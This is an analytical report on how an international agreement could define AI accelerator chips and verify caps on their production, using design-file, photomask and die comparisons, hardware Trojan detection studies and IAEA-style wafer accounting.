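Some chips that are not AI accelerators also use HBM. AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card from 2019, has 16 GB of it, and Broadcom has used it in router chips. A minimum capacity would exclude both, since the H100 has 80 GB. It would be less help with Intel's Xeon Max server processors, which have 64 GB.

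The number of matrix units on a die matters much more than whether it has any, because the phone processor, the gaming GPU and the car chip all have them. Tesla's car chip has 18,432 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit numbers, while the H100 has 270,336 for 16-bit numbers. Intel's mining chip could be mistaken for an AI chip because it has 258 identical blocks, but these compute the Bitcoin hash with additions and bit operations and cannot multiply matrices.

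A TPP threshold of 4,800 separates the accelerators from every other chip in the table except the RTX 4090. Newer chips for other uses are approaching or passing that level. Nvidia advertises about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its Thor car computer. That is a TPP of 8,000 if the figure counts no skipped multiplications, or 4,000 if skipped multiplications make up half of it. CSET also found three server processors from the start-up Tachyum that might need a full licence.

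CSET pointed out that a CPU's TPP is hard to calculate because BIS had not said which clock speed to use. Intel's Xeon Max 9480 has a TPP of about 1,700 at its base speed and 2,400 when all its cores run faster. The difference matters because the rule has thresholds at 1,600 and 2,400.

A link-speed limit of 400 GB a second would catch both accelerators and wrongly flag only the switch chip. The RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-centre card that uses the same die, both fall far below that limit. A link test would therefore miss some chips that even their maker calls AI chips.

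Checking for an interposer gives almost the same results as checking for HBM, because designers use interposers largely to connect HBM. Checking for both adds little information, though an inspector at a packaging firm may find the interposer easier to see.

**Power.** Both accelerators use more than 200 watts, but so do the gaming GPU, the switch chip and many server processors. An inspector at a fab could not measure power use, because the dies are still on the wafer. Makers and owners can also change a finished chip's power limit.

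Price is another popular way to recognise an AI chip. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a device costing less than an H100, which it prices at $40,000, cannot contain one. That is true, and it rules out most laptops. But a few gaming cards can match an H100's TPP for far less money, and a foundry sells wafers without knowing what the finished cards will cost.

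### Two or three features together

The next table applies these tests to the seven chips. It treats the H100 and the Groq chip as AI chips and the RTX 4090 as a consumer product, which is how Nvidia sells it.

| Test | AI accelerators missed | Other chips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Die of at least 600 mm² | None | RTX 4090 |
| More than 30 billion transistors | Groq | RTX 4090, Tomahawk 4 |
| HBM | Groq | None |
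| Any matrix units | None | RTX 4090, A17 Pro, Tesla FSD |
| TPP of at least 4,800 | None | RTX 4090 |
| Links of at least 400 GB a second | None | Tomahawk 4 |
| Interposer | Groq | None |
| Power of at least 200 watts | None | RTX 4090, Tomahawk 4 |
| HBM and matrix units | Groq | None |
| TPP of at least 4,800, and links of at least 400 GB a second | None | None |
| TPP of at least 4,800, and either HBM or such links | None | None |

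The two signs in the MIRI passage, HBM and matrix units, distinguish AI chips well from phone processors, mining chips and switches. This supports the passage's main example, because nobody who had a die under a microscope would confuse an H100 with a phone processor. The signs work less well at the edges of the class, missing Groq's chips, the Rubin CPX and the D1, and wrongly flagging the Xeon Max, which has matrix units in every core.

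A test that combines arithmetic with link speed classifies all seven chips correctly, because the two features fail on different chips. The RTX 4090 has plenty of arithmetic but slow links, while the switch has fast links and no arithmetic. The perfect score is partly due to choosing limits to fit a handful of chips, and the combination misses the L40S, which is not in the table.

Adding HBM as an alternative to links would help identify accelerators that have fast memory but few connections to other chips. The three-part test would still miss the L40S. It would also miss the H20 if an authority relied on the declared TPP instead of counting the matrix units on the die.

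The L40S poses a different kind of problem because it uses the same AD102 die as the RTX 4090. A test of the bare silicon must put both in the same class, so it either includes a consumer product or misses a data-centre card. More microscopes or better thresholds cannot fix this, because the two products only become different after the die leaves the fab.

### When designers know the rule

IAPS objects that designers would change their chips in response to a definition. This has already happened with the 2022 US controls, which used a combined test of arithmetic and link speed. Nvidia slowed the links of the A800 and H800 to stay outside them. A feature that identifies AI chips well can become useless in a legal definition if designers can easily give it up.

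The features differ in how much a designer loses by removing them. A chip without HBM needs another source of fast data, and Groq's alternative takes hundreds of chips for a large model. Slow links hurt training more than running trained models. Removing arithmetic units makes the chip slower at the work that the cap is meant to limit, so this form of avoidance would serve the authority's purpose.

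An authority therefore has a further reason to base its cap on all the arithmetic units in a package, working or not. HBM and links would then help it decide which chips to examine first, but would not determine whether a chip counts. IAPS's objection is much weaker against this kind of rule, although designers could still argue about clock speeds and which circuits are arithmetic units.

The MIRI draft might also keep the signs useful for longer, because it would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. If designers complied, accelerators in five years would look much like today's. But enforcing the restriction would require a definition of AI chips, and work on gaming GPUs could continue if the definition left them out. The RTX 5090 already has a quarter more TPP than the RTX 4090.

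A definition that no longer worked could be hard to change. Under the draft, the technical body proposes changes to definitions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Either could therefore block a change aimed at its own chipmakers. The head of the technical body could make urgent changes for 30 days without approval, but only to the limits on training and on groups of chips and to the boundaries of restricted research. This power does not cover the definition of AI chips for production monitoring.

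The limit on unmonitored chips will also have to fall if AI research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and conclude that the limit would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from 48 RTX 4090s, it would reach a single card after about three and a half years. The draft's research restrictions are meant to prevent this. MIRI says that most CPUs and gaming GPUs do not need monitoring for now, but that governments will eventually have to adjust what they count.

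A fixed boundary between AI chips and all others would therefore be either high enough to leave out gaming cards that become more useful for AI every year or low enough to include phones. An authority could reduce this problem with a middle category for chips such as the AD102, Thor and the fastest server processors. Makers would report how many of these chips they produce and who buys them, but would not have to follow each one to a monitored facility.

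## Checking design files, photomasks and finished silicon against each other

To enforce a cap that counts every arithmetic unit on a die, inspectors have to find those units. The best time to look is at tape-out, when the foundry has a file with every shape on the chip but has not yet printed a wafer. An inspection that starts there would compare the declared product with the design file, the design file with the photomasks, and the photomasks with dies sampled from finished wafers.

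Suppose a fab declares a television chip but intends to make an accelerator. If it shows the inspector the accelerator's design file, the file will not match the declaration. If it shows the file of a real television chip, the accelerator's masks will not match the file. If it also shows television chip masks and swaps them for the accelerator's after the inspection, the sampled dies will not match the file.

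The three comparisons only test what the silicon is. Sophgo's order could have passed all of them, because Sophgo did sell AI chips and its declaration was false only about the buyer. The comparisons also can't distinguish an RTX 4090 from an L40S, since Nvidia uses one design file for both.

### What a layout file contains

Designers deliver layouts in GDSII, a format from the 1970s, or its more compact successor, OASIS. Both describe a chip as a long list of polygons, each with a layer number and the coordinates of its corners, usually in steps of a nanometre or less. Neither format records what the circuit does. Blocks have names, but the designer chooses them, so an inspector should ignore them.

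A modern chip has too many shapes to list one by one, so both formats let a designer draw a block once and then place copies of it by reference. GDSII has a record for regular grids that gives the block, the number of rows and columns, and the spacing. A memory of a million cells can take up one small drawing and one such record. Blocks can contain other blocks, so the file is a hierarchy.

Accelerator designs contain repeated blocks at several levels of this hierarchy. An inspector who counts the multiply-accumulate units in one of the H100's 144 identical blocks can multiply by 144 to get the die's total. A program can also write the same design with every copy drawn in full instead of referenced, so the inspector's software must be able to find repeated shapes by itself.

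To confirm that a repeated block multiplies, the inspector has to work out its circuit from the shapes. Software matches the shapes to standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that foundries supply to designers. It then follows the wires between the cells to produce a netlist, a list of the components and their connections. Chip designers already use such software to check that a layout matches the intended circuit. Once the inspector has a block's netlist, they can simulate the block, feed in three numbers and check whether the output is A × B + C.

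Arithmetic circuits are hard to overlook because they take so many cells. The simplest multiplier for two 8-bit numbers uses 64 logic gates to form the partial products and 56 small adders to sum them, about 120 cells in all. The 18,432 multipliers in Tesla's car chip would need more than 2 million cells, not counting the circuits that keep the running totals.

Memory blocks are even more regular. On-chip memory normally takes six transistors per bit, so the 0.23 GB on Groq's first chip uses about 11 billion transistors, or 41 percent of the chip's total. Server processors also have large memories, but on an accelerator much of the memory usually sits in small pieces beside the arithmetic units, which is easy to see in the layout.

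The file also shows the edge strip and the dense grid of contacts that mark an HBM interface. The contacts are on the top layers, so a design house could show an inspector only those layers without revealing the circuitry underneath.

### From the file to the masks

An inspector who laid a picture of a mask over the design file would find differences everywhere, because foundries change the design before making the masks. The light that prints a chip blurs fine details, so foundries distort the shapes in advance to make them print correctly, a step called optical proximity correction. They also split dense layers over several masks and add filler patterns and test structures.

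The inspector could rerun the correction on the design file and compare the result with the mask, or simulate what the mask would print and compare that with the design. The first method requires the foundry's correction recipe, which is a trade secret. The second requires less from the foundry, but the inspector has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

Mask shops already inspect every mask, because a defect on it reappears on every wafer printed with it. If a mask holds several copies of a chip, a machine can compare the copies and flag any difference. If it holds only one, the machine has to compare the mask with the data the shop used to write it.

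Only comparing a mask with its design data is useful to an authority, because two copies of an undeclared accelerator on the same mask would match each other. The H100 is so large that only one copy fits on a mask, so its maker has to use the data. By area, a mask has room for eight phone processors, so their maker could compare copies instead. An authority would therefore have to require the comparison with the data for every design, and see for itself that the data came from the declared file. There seems to be no public record of an outside authority trying this.

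### Sealing, registering and counting mask sets

Mask sets are worth registering because a fab can't print a chip without one and there are few of them. A 5-nanometre design needs roughly 80 plates, and a difficult plate can take a machine ten hours or more to write. If every plate took ten hours, a secret extra set would occupy one machine for about a month.

Fabs also track masks closely for their own reasons. Each mask carries an identification code and travels in a closed pod, and the printing machine reads the code before it exposes a wafer. An authority could copy these codes into a register, together with the design, the customer and the number of mask sets.

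Seals work well for masks that a fab is not using. A treaty that ended production of a chip could require the chip's masks to be sealed in storage, and the fab could not resume production without breaking a seal. Seals could have confirmed TSMC's claim that it had stopped making the dies that were found in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

The register would also help laboratories that take purchased products apart. An authority that kept an image of every registered mask set could routinely match a die from a finished product to a particular customer's order, as investigators reportedly did with Sophgo's.

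Keeping the register accurate would take some work, because fabs replace masks that get dirty or wear out, and may use several sets at once for a popular chip. Some masks also carry small designs from several customers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make most of their advanced masks themselves, so no independent mask shop could confirm their numbers. For the most advanced layers, Hoya and AGC could do so instead, because these two Japanese companies supply nearly all the blank plates.

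### The Bochum experiment

The best public test of comparing silicon with a design file comes from a 2023 paper, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The researchers worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip between design and delivery.

One member of the team, Thorben Moos, had earlier designed chips at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres and had them manufactured. He couldn't alter the finished chips, so he altered the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). His colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. The experiment closely models a false declaration, in which the declared file doesn't match the silicon.

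Moos replaced ten cells in each design file with others of the same size. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), the public record of the data, describes four of the ten as filler cells, which only take up space, and six as working standard cells.

The team prepared each chip from the back and took several thousand pictures of its lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, laid the design file over them and cut out every cell. It then checked whether each cell looked like others that the file listed as the same type. The main clue was the pattern of vias, small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next and appear as bright dots.

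They found 37 of the 40 changes, including every exchanged filler cell. All three misses were working cells on the 28-nanometre chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a new method. The table gives both results for the six working cells on each chip.

| Process | Found in 2023 | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
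|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 0 | 91 |

The 2023 false alarms total 496 among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. A person can check 496 cells by hand. At the same rate, a die with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, so inspectors could not check a large accelerator this way.

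Six changes per chip is also a small test. A method that misses one change in three would still find all six about 9 percent of the time. The 2026 improvement is weaker evidence than the original result because three of the six researchers, including Moos, had worked on the first experiment, and the team developed its method on the same pictures it used for testing.

### Cells that look alike

The 2023 results did not show whether the 28-nanometre misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. To try to separate the two causes, Dorschel and colleagues took up to 50 examples of each type of cell, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed most of the noise and left a clean pattern for every type.

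They then compared types of the same width but different function. The score is the share of vias that coincide:

similarity = vias that match / all vias in both cells

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, and 0.50 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65. Most of the pairs that scored 1 were opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

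Better images would not help a method that relies on vias tell such a pair apart. In a computer model, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a small 28-nanometre processor, which gave every program the highest level of access. They expect look-alike cells to become more common at finer processes, though they tested only one cell library for each process. Designers can avoid this problem by leaving out the nine cell types in the five pairs, which made the test processor only 0.013 percent larger.

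### Harder and easier than finding an accelerator

Hunting for Trojans is much harder than checking a cap in one respect, because far fewer cells are wrong. The Bochum team had to find ten wrong cells among several hundred thousand, while a falsely declared accelerator would have millions. Look-alike cells are a serious problem for a defence ministry that fears sabotage, but they hardly matter to an inspector counting arithmetic arrays, because exchanging an inverter for a buffer does not add a multiplier.

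This inspector also needs far fewer pictures. If arithmetic arrays fill a tenth of a die, pictures of 29 randomly chosen spots have a 95 percent chance of showing at least one array, by the sampling formula used earlier for purchased chips. If each spot were 156 micrometres wide, all 29 would cover less than a thousandth of an H100's die.

In another respect, the Bochum team had the easier task. Its design file was correct in all but ten places, so it could use the thousands of correct cells to line up the pictures and learn what each cell type looked like. A fab hiding an accelerator would supply a false file or none.

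Even a completely false file helps an inspector, because the pictures will not match it at all, which proves the declaration false. If the fab supplies no file, the inspector has to work out the circuit from the silicon, which takes much more work than comparing the silicon with a file. An agreement should therefore treat a missing file as a violation in itself.

### Finer processes and X-rays

Bochum's blind test went down only to 28 nanometres, several generations behind the processes used for leading AI chips. Karadağ and colleagues, who reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering, describe a widening gap between academic work and modern processes. No one appears to have published a similar blind test at 7 or 5 nanometres.

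Engineers have since stripped a 10-nanometre chip layer by layer with an ion beam and taken pictures sharp enough to show single vias. Uneven contrast in the wiring images defeated conventional software, but machine learning looked more promising. *DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) describes an image model that was trained to turn noisy microscope pictures into clean layouts and detected altered shapes with more than 91 percent accuracy. The test covered 0.2 percent of the area of one small processor from an internet-connected device. That accuracy is too low for finding a single changed cell, but it would be ample for finding an array of thousands.

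Electron microscopy destroys the die, but X-ray imaging could avoid that. In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues imaged a 16-nanometre chip at a synchrotron, a large ring-shaped machine that produces very bright X-rays. In the three-dimensional image, the connections in the lowest wiring layer matched the design file. The researchers then put a false wiring pattern into the file, as Moos later did with cells, and software found the mismatch. They demonstrated this on a small patch and reported no counts of misses or false alarms.

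X-ray imaging is slow. Imaging a square 300 micrometres wide at a coarse resolution of 500 nanometres took 30 hours, and imaging a circle 40 micrometres wide at 19 nanometres took 60 hours. At the speed of the coarse scan, an H100 die would take about 31 years. Holler and colleagues expected brighter sources and better optics to allow a square millimetre to be imaged at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. At that speed, an H100 die would still take nearly three years.

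The resolution of X-ray imaging has improved faster than its speed. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports images of a chip from a 7-nanometre process at a resolution of 4 nanometres, made at the Swiss institute's own synchrotron. The researchers had to destroy the chip to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory reduce to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). In 2025, members of the same group still considered such methods too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

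An inspectorate can't take every suspicious chip to a synchrotron. Commercial laboratory X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray tomography* (2026). That is too coarse to show cells and vias, but fine enough to show memory blocks, which are often tens of micrometres wide, and HBM contacts, which are about 50 micrometres apart. Inspectors could use a laboratory machine to check a die's floor plan and contacts without destroying it, and use the electron microscope only on the few dies that look wrong.

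### The secrecy of design files

Design houses will object that the layout file is their most valuable asset. A rival with the file could copy the chip or learn its weaknesses, and would see the product a year or more before it went on sale. Some customers, such as defence firms, have stronger reasons for secrecy. Every extra copy also gives attackers another place to alter the file, and Dorschel and colleagues already list the foundry's file storage as a possible point of attack.

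The objection gets weaker once a chip is on sale, because anyone with a good laboratory can then open it. It still has some force, because the design file would give a rival the complete design at once. Recovering the design from silicon takes a great deal of time and equipment worth millions of dollars, and the result has errors.

One part of a solution, using redacted design files, has already been tested. The files that Puschner and colleagues published contain only the outline of each cell and a code name for its type, without transistors or wiring. Dorschel and colleagues used these files for their re-analysis, so their 2026 results show that software can check silicon against a heavily redacted layout, at least down to 28 nanometres.

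An inspector could learn from a redacted file that a chip contains, say, 20,000 copies of the same group of 200 cells, but not whether the group multiplies, because that depends on the wiring. The inspector could ask to see the full layout of one copy, which would show whether it multiplies and expose only a tiny part of the design.

An inspector could read the complete design file on a computer at the foundry, which already has a copy, and take away only a short report. TSMC says it made almost 12,000 products for more than 500 customers in 2024, but inspectors would have fewer files than that to read each year, because many of the products use older processes and each design needs only one full inspection. Some design houses would still worry about what an inspector from a rival country might remember.

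No government seems to have tried this with chip layouts, but Britain has done something similar with software. Since 2010 security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury have examined the source code of Huawei's telecoms equipment, at Huawei's expense. This showed that a company will disclose its secrets if it wants access to a market badly enough. But in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported difficulty confirming that the code its staff had read was the code running in the equipment, which is the problem the three comparisons are meant to solve.

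**Automated classifiers.** A program could read the design file inside the foundry and report only a category, such as "no large arithmetic arrays", "below the threshold", "above the threshold" or "unclear". With four categories, the report reveals at most two bits about the design. The authority and the design house would both need to examine the program beforehand and be sure that nobody had changed it since.

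Researchers have built many of the parts for these checks. Of the 187 papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 77 deal with analysing netlists, and some of that work sorts the gates of a circuit into adders, multipliers and other functions. Karadağ and colleagues criticise the field for overly idealised assumptions. Only 30 of the 187 papers came with published software or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results for seven. Companies rarely share real designs, so developers would have to train a classifier on small public circuits and then apply it to the largest commercial ones. Nobody appears to have publicly tested such a classifier on layouts designed to mislead it.

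At tape-out, the foundry would keep the design file and give the authority only its hash, a short string of digits that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing one corner of one polygon produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. If a sampled die later looked suspicious, the authority could demand the file and recompute the hash to check whether the file was the original.

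A hash alone doesn't show what the file contains. A foundry could deposit the hash of a television chip's design file and make an accelerator instead, and no one would know unless they compared a die with the file. The foundry also changes the data when it prepares the masks, so it would have to deposit another hash for the mask data.

A finer version would limit how much of its design a design house has to reveal. The foundry could divide the layout into 10,000 tiles and deposit a hash of each. The inspector would then pick 300 tiles at random and compare them with the same places on a die. If 1 percent of the tiles were false, the inspector would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one while seeing 3 percent of the design.

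Software companies routinely use hashes to protect downloads. Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting design files against tampering on their way to the foundry, and this protection relies on the same mathematics. There is no public sign that anyone has used hashes to check a chip factory's declarations. Hashes cost almost nothing, so an agreement could require them from its first day, before the parties agree on who may open the files.

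## Wafer accounting and the lesson of nuclear safeguards

An inspector can learn what a fab makes from design files, photomasks and sampled dies, but not how much it makes. Checking a production cap requires knowing both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has the longest experience of checking quantities inside working plants. Since 1962 its inspectors have visited civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium into weapons.

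### Material balance, seals and inspections

A government under IAEA safeguards declares its nuclear plants and hands over their floor plans, which inspectors compare with the buildings. The operator divides each plant into material balance areas, zones where it can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. It records every transfer and, at set times, measures everything it holds. The difference between the records and this stocktaking is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the formula:

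MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock at the end. An area that starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 290 should hold 510. If the operator finds 507, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

In a store of fuel rods, which people can count, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, some MUF is normal because no instrument is exact, so inspectors compare the MUF with the expected measurement error, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). That error can be a serious problem in a large plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a 1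 percent error could lose 80 kilograms, ten times that amount, without raising an alarm.

Measuring everything at every visit would take too long, so the IAEA puts tamper-evident seals on stored containers and points cameras at them. If the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody touched the containers, the last count still holds. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

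Inspectors typically come every month, every three months or once a year, depending on the material, and make some visits at random times. They measure many containers roughly, to catch a thief who emptied a few, and a random sample precisely, to catch one who took a little from each of many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Some operators must also declare certain deliveries on arrival and leave them in place for a fixed time, so that inspectors arriving at short notice can check them.

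### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted these checks. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to see two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded a full declaration and gave inspectors much wider powers. Thorne led one of the teams that then went in.

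Iraq's declaration of April 1991 left out its uranium enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Iraq described Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but the first inspection team noticed that the site had needed a huge supply of electricity, which did not fit that use. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project who had worked with calutrons, machines that separate uranium with giant magnets, then studied photographs of the buildings. The second team went looking for the magnets and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying equipment out of a military camp. In July, Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

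The first team soon located most of the material in the IAEA's accounts at Tuwaitha, so the accounts had not failed. The hidden programme used other uranium in buildings that the inspectors never visited. It was on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to build one or two weapons from declared highly enriched uranium that was under safeguards, according to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). Inspectors would have found the uranium missing at their next count, which could have been months away. A wafer balance at a fab would have the same weakness, because it shows a loss only after the wafers are gone.

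Governments responded to Iraq in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each country adopts separately. A country that adopts it must also report uranium mines, other buildings on its nuclear sites, certain research, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places, generally at 24 hours' notice. With some restrictions, they can also go elsewhere in the country and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. They still rely heavily on national intelligence agencies to suggest where to look.

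By mid-2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says the IAEA has drawn its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. No government is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol, but this record is short and few governments have tested it.

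Inspectors also need a government's continued cooperation. Iran has kept them out of its most sensitive plants since June 2025, so the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for that year on 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. France, Germany, the UK and the United States protested in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026).

### A balance sheet for wafers

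An inspector could do the same sum at a fab:

wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + wafers in process

For a monthly check, the inspector also has to count the wafers already in the fab. If a wafer takes three months to finish, a fab that starts 50,000 a month holds about 150,000 at any time. The table shows a month in which 2 percent of the wafers started are unaccounted for.

| Entry | Wafers |
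|---|---|
| In process at the start of the month | 150,000 |
| Started during the month | 50,000 |
| Shipped | 46,000 |
| Scrapped | 3,000 |
| Expected in process at the end | 151,000 |
| Counted at the end | 150,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,000 |

At 63 dies per wafer, the 1,000 missing wafers could hold about 63,000 dies the size of Nvidia's H100. If 44 percent were flawless, as in the earlier estimate, 28,000 would remain. That many H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could repeat GPT-4's training in about three weeks.

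At a plant handling uranium powder, a gap of 2 percent might be measurement error. Measurement error can't explain a gap at a fab, because wafers, like fuel rods, are separate items that can be counted. Each one carries an engraved number that the fab's machines read as it moves along the line. At $10,000 a wafer, losing 1,000 a month would also cost the fab $10 million, so an honest manager would want to know where they went.

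The authority would need this precision because the 160 wafers that could supply a data centre with 10,000 H100s are only 0.3 percent of this fab's monthly starts. If it accepted a 2 percent gap, it could miss enough wafers for six such data centres every month.

Any gap in the balance would attract attention, so a cheating fab would try to make the totals match. It could leave 1,000 wafers out of its declared starts and every later line of the balance. Inspectors could catch this by comparing the starts with deliveries of blank wafers, most of which come from about five companies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists silicon wafers among the supplies that governments could restrict. Fabs also run many blank wafers as tests and reuse some of them, so the balance would need a separate line for test wafers.

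The fab could also report the 1,000 wafers as scrap. Inspectors could borrow the IAEA's rule for deliveries and make the fab keep every scrapped wafer for a few weeks. Suppose the fab reports 4,000 scrapped wafers, but 1,000 of them are somewhere else. An inspector who picks 11 wafer numbers at random from the scrap list and asks to see those wafers has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

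### Yield as a hiding place

Keeping the scrapped wafers does not account for the faulty dies on finished wafers. Suppose a fab openly makes 10,000 wafers of accelerators a month, or 630,000 dies, and reports that 60 percent of the dies work when 70 percent do. The fab would have 63,000 unreported working dies a month, as many as the 1,000 missing wafers would hold if every die on them worked. The wafer count would still balance, and the product label would still be accurate.

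An outsider would find it hard to challenge the 60 percent. Foundries keep their yields secret because customers could use them to bargain and rivals could work out costs from them. Yields also vary widely. The earlier figures for Huawei's dies were 20 percent at SMIC and at least 49 percent at TSMC. Even a company's own managers may struggle to check its yields. PhoneArena's *Samsung execs accused of doctoring 5nm chip yield results* describes an accusation that Samsung executives falsified yields to hide stolen funds. Though only an allegation, it shows why an authority could not simply accept a reported yield.

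The authority could avoid relying on yields by counting every printed die against the cap and giving credit only for faulty dies that the maker destroys in front of an inspector. The authority could still work out the yield by subtraction, so it would have to keep the figures confidential, as the IAEA does with governments' declarations. Without the credit, the rule would be unfair to the foundry with the lower yield. At the yields above, SMIC would use about two and a half times as much of the cap per working die as TSMC.

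### Wafers that leave under another name

A wafer balance can reveal missing wafers but not mislabelled ones. Sophgo's order would have passed this check, since TSMC started, finished and shipped the wafers as ordinary business. An order of accelerators labelled as phone chips would also pass.

Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers of phone processors, with 640 dies per wafer, but prints accelerators on 1,000 of them. Its other records would contain entries that do not match a phone chip.

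| Record | All 10,000 wafers are phone processors | 1,000 wafers are accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Die count | 6.4 million small dies | 5.76 million small dies and 63,000 large ones |
| Use of the phone chip's masks | At least 10,000 wafers for each layer | As few as 9,000 wafers for each layer |
| Printing-machine logs | Mask codes from one design | Mask codes from two designs |
| Test records | One test program | A second program for the large dies |
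| Packaging orders | Small packages | Some large packages, probably with high-bandwidth memory |

A fab can easily explain away a shortfall in its die count by understating its yield. If 70 percent of the phone processors work but the fab delivers about 4 million instead of 4.5 million, it can account for the difference by reporting a yield of 63 percent.

A shortfall in mask use is harder to explain. A finished wafer must have passed under every mask in the set at least once. Fabs sometimes strip a badly printed layer and print it again, but this only raises the count. If the phone chip's masks have printed 9,000 wafers, the fab cannot have made 10,000 wafers of that chip with them. The authority would have to know about every set in use, which is one reason for the mask register described earlier.

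Testing leaves physical evidence as well as files. A machine tests the dies on a wafer by pressing a card of fine needles against their contacts, and each card fits only one contact pattern. A fab that declares only phone processors should not own a card for a large die with thousands of memory connections. The large dies must also be packaged, and a packaging firm that joins them to memory will have its own orders and invoices.

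Inspectors can catch a false declaration by comparing it with records that the same party had to write for other purposes. Syria told the IAEA it had bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

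Unlike Syria, a fab controls most of the records and could rewrite them together. Inspectors should therefore copy them while production is under way. At some nuclear plants, operators already give the IAEA detailed data on each item almost as soon as they record it. A fab could deposit a hash of its logs every day, as proposed earlier for design files. A fab that was hiding chips would then have to commit to a false account roughly three months before the wafers were finished, without knowing which ones an inspector would sample.

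Records from mask-blank makers, packaging firms and memory suppliers would be better still, since each covers part of the production process. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests working with the three main suppliers of chip-design software, who might notice a team preparing an accelerator for a fab that has not declared one. These outside records are much less useful where one government controls both the fab and its suppliers.

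People can also contradict the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes, including for claims about chip production. The engineers who adjust the machines for a new product would know that a large die was not a phone processor, but reporting it would be dangerous in some countries.

Fabs would object to showing all of this to outsiders. IAEA rules let a government ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors measure only what goes in and comes out. A foundry would probably want that boundary around its whole clean room. This would be enough for the wafer balance, but inspectors would lose the mask counts and machine logs they need to find mislabelled wafers. A program inside the fab could compare the records and report only mismatches, like the classifiers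 suggested for design files.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

An IAEA inspector can check a container's label by holding a radiation detector against the container and measuring how enriched the uranium is, but no instrument can measure a chip's purpose. This is why the RTX 4090 and the L40S, which use the same die, are so hard to tell apart.

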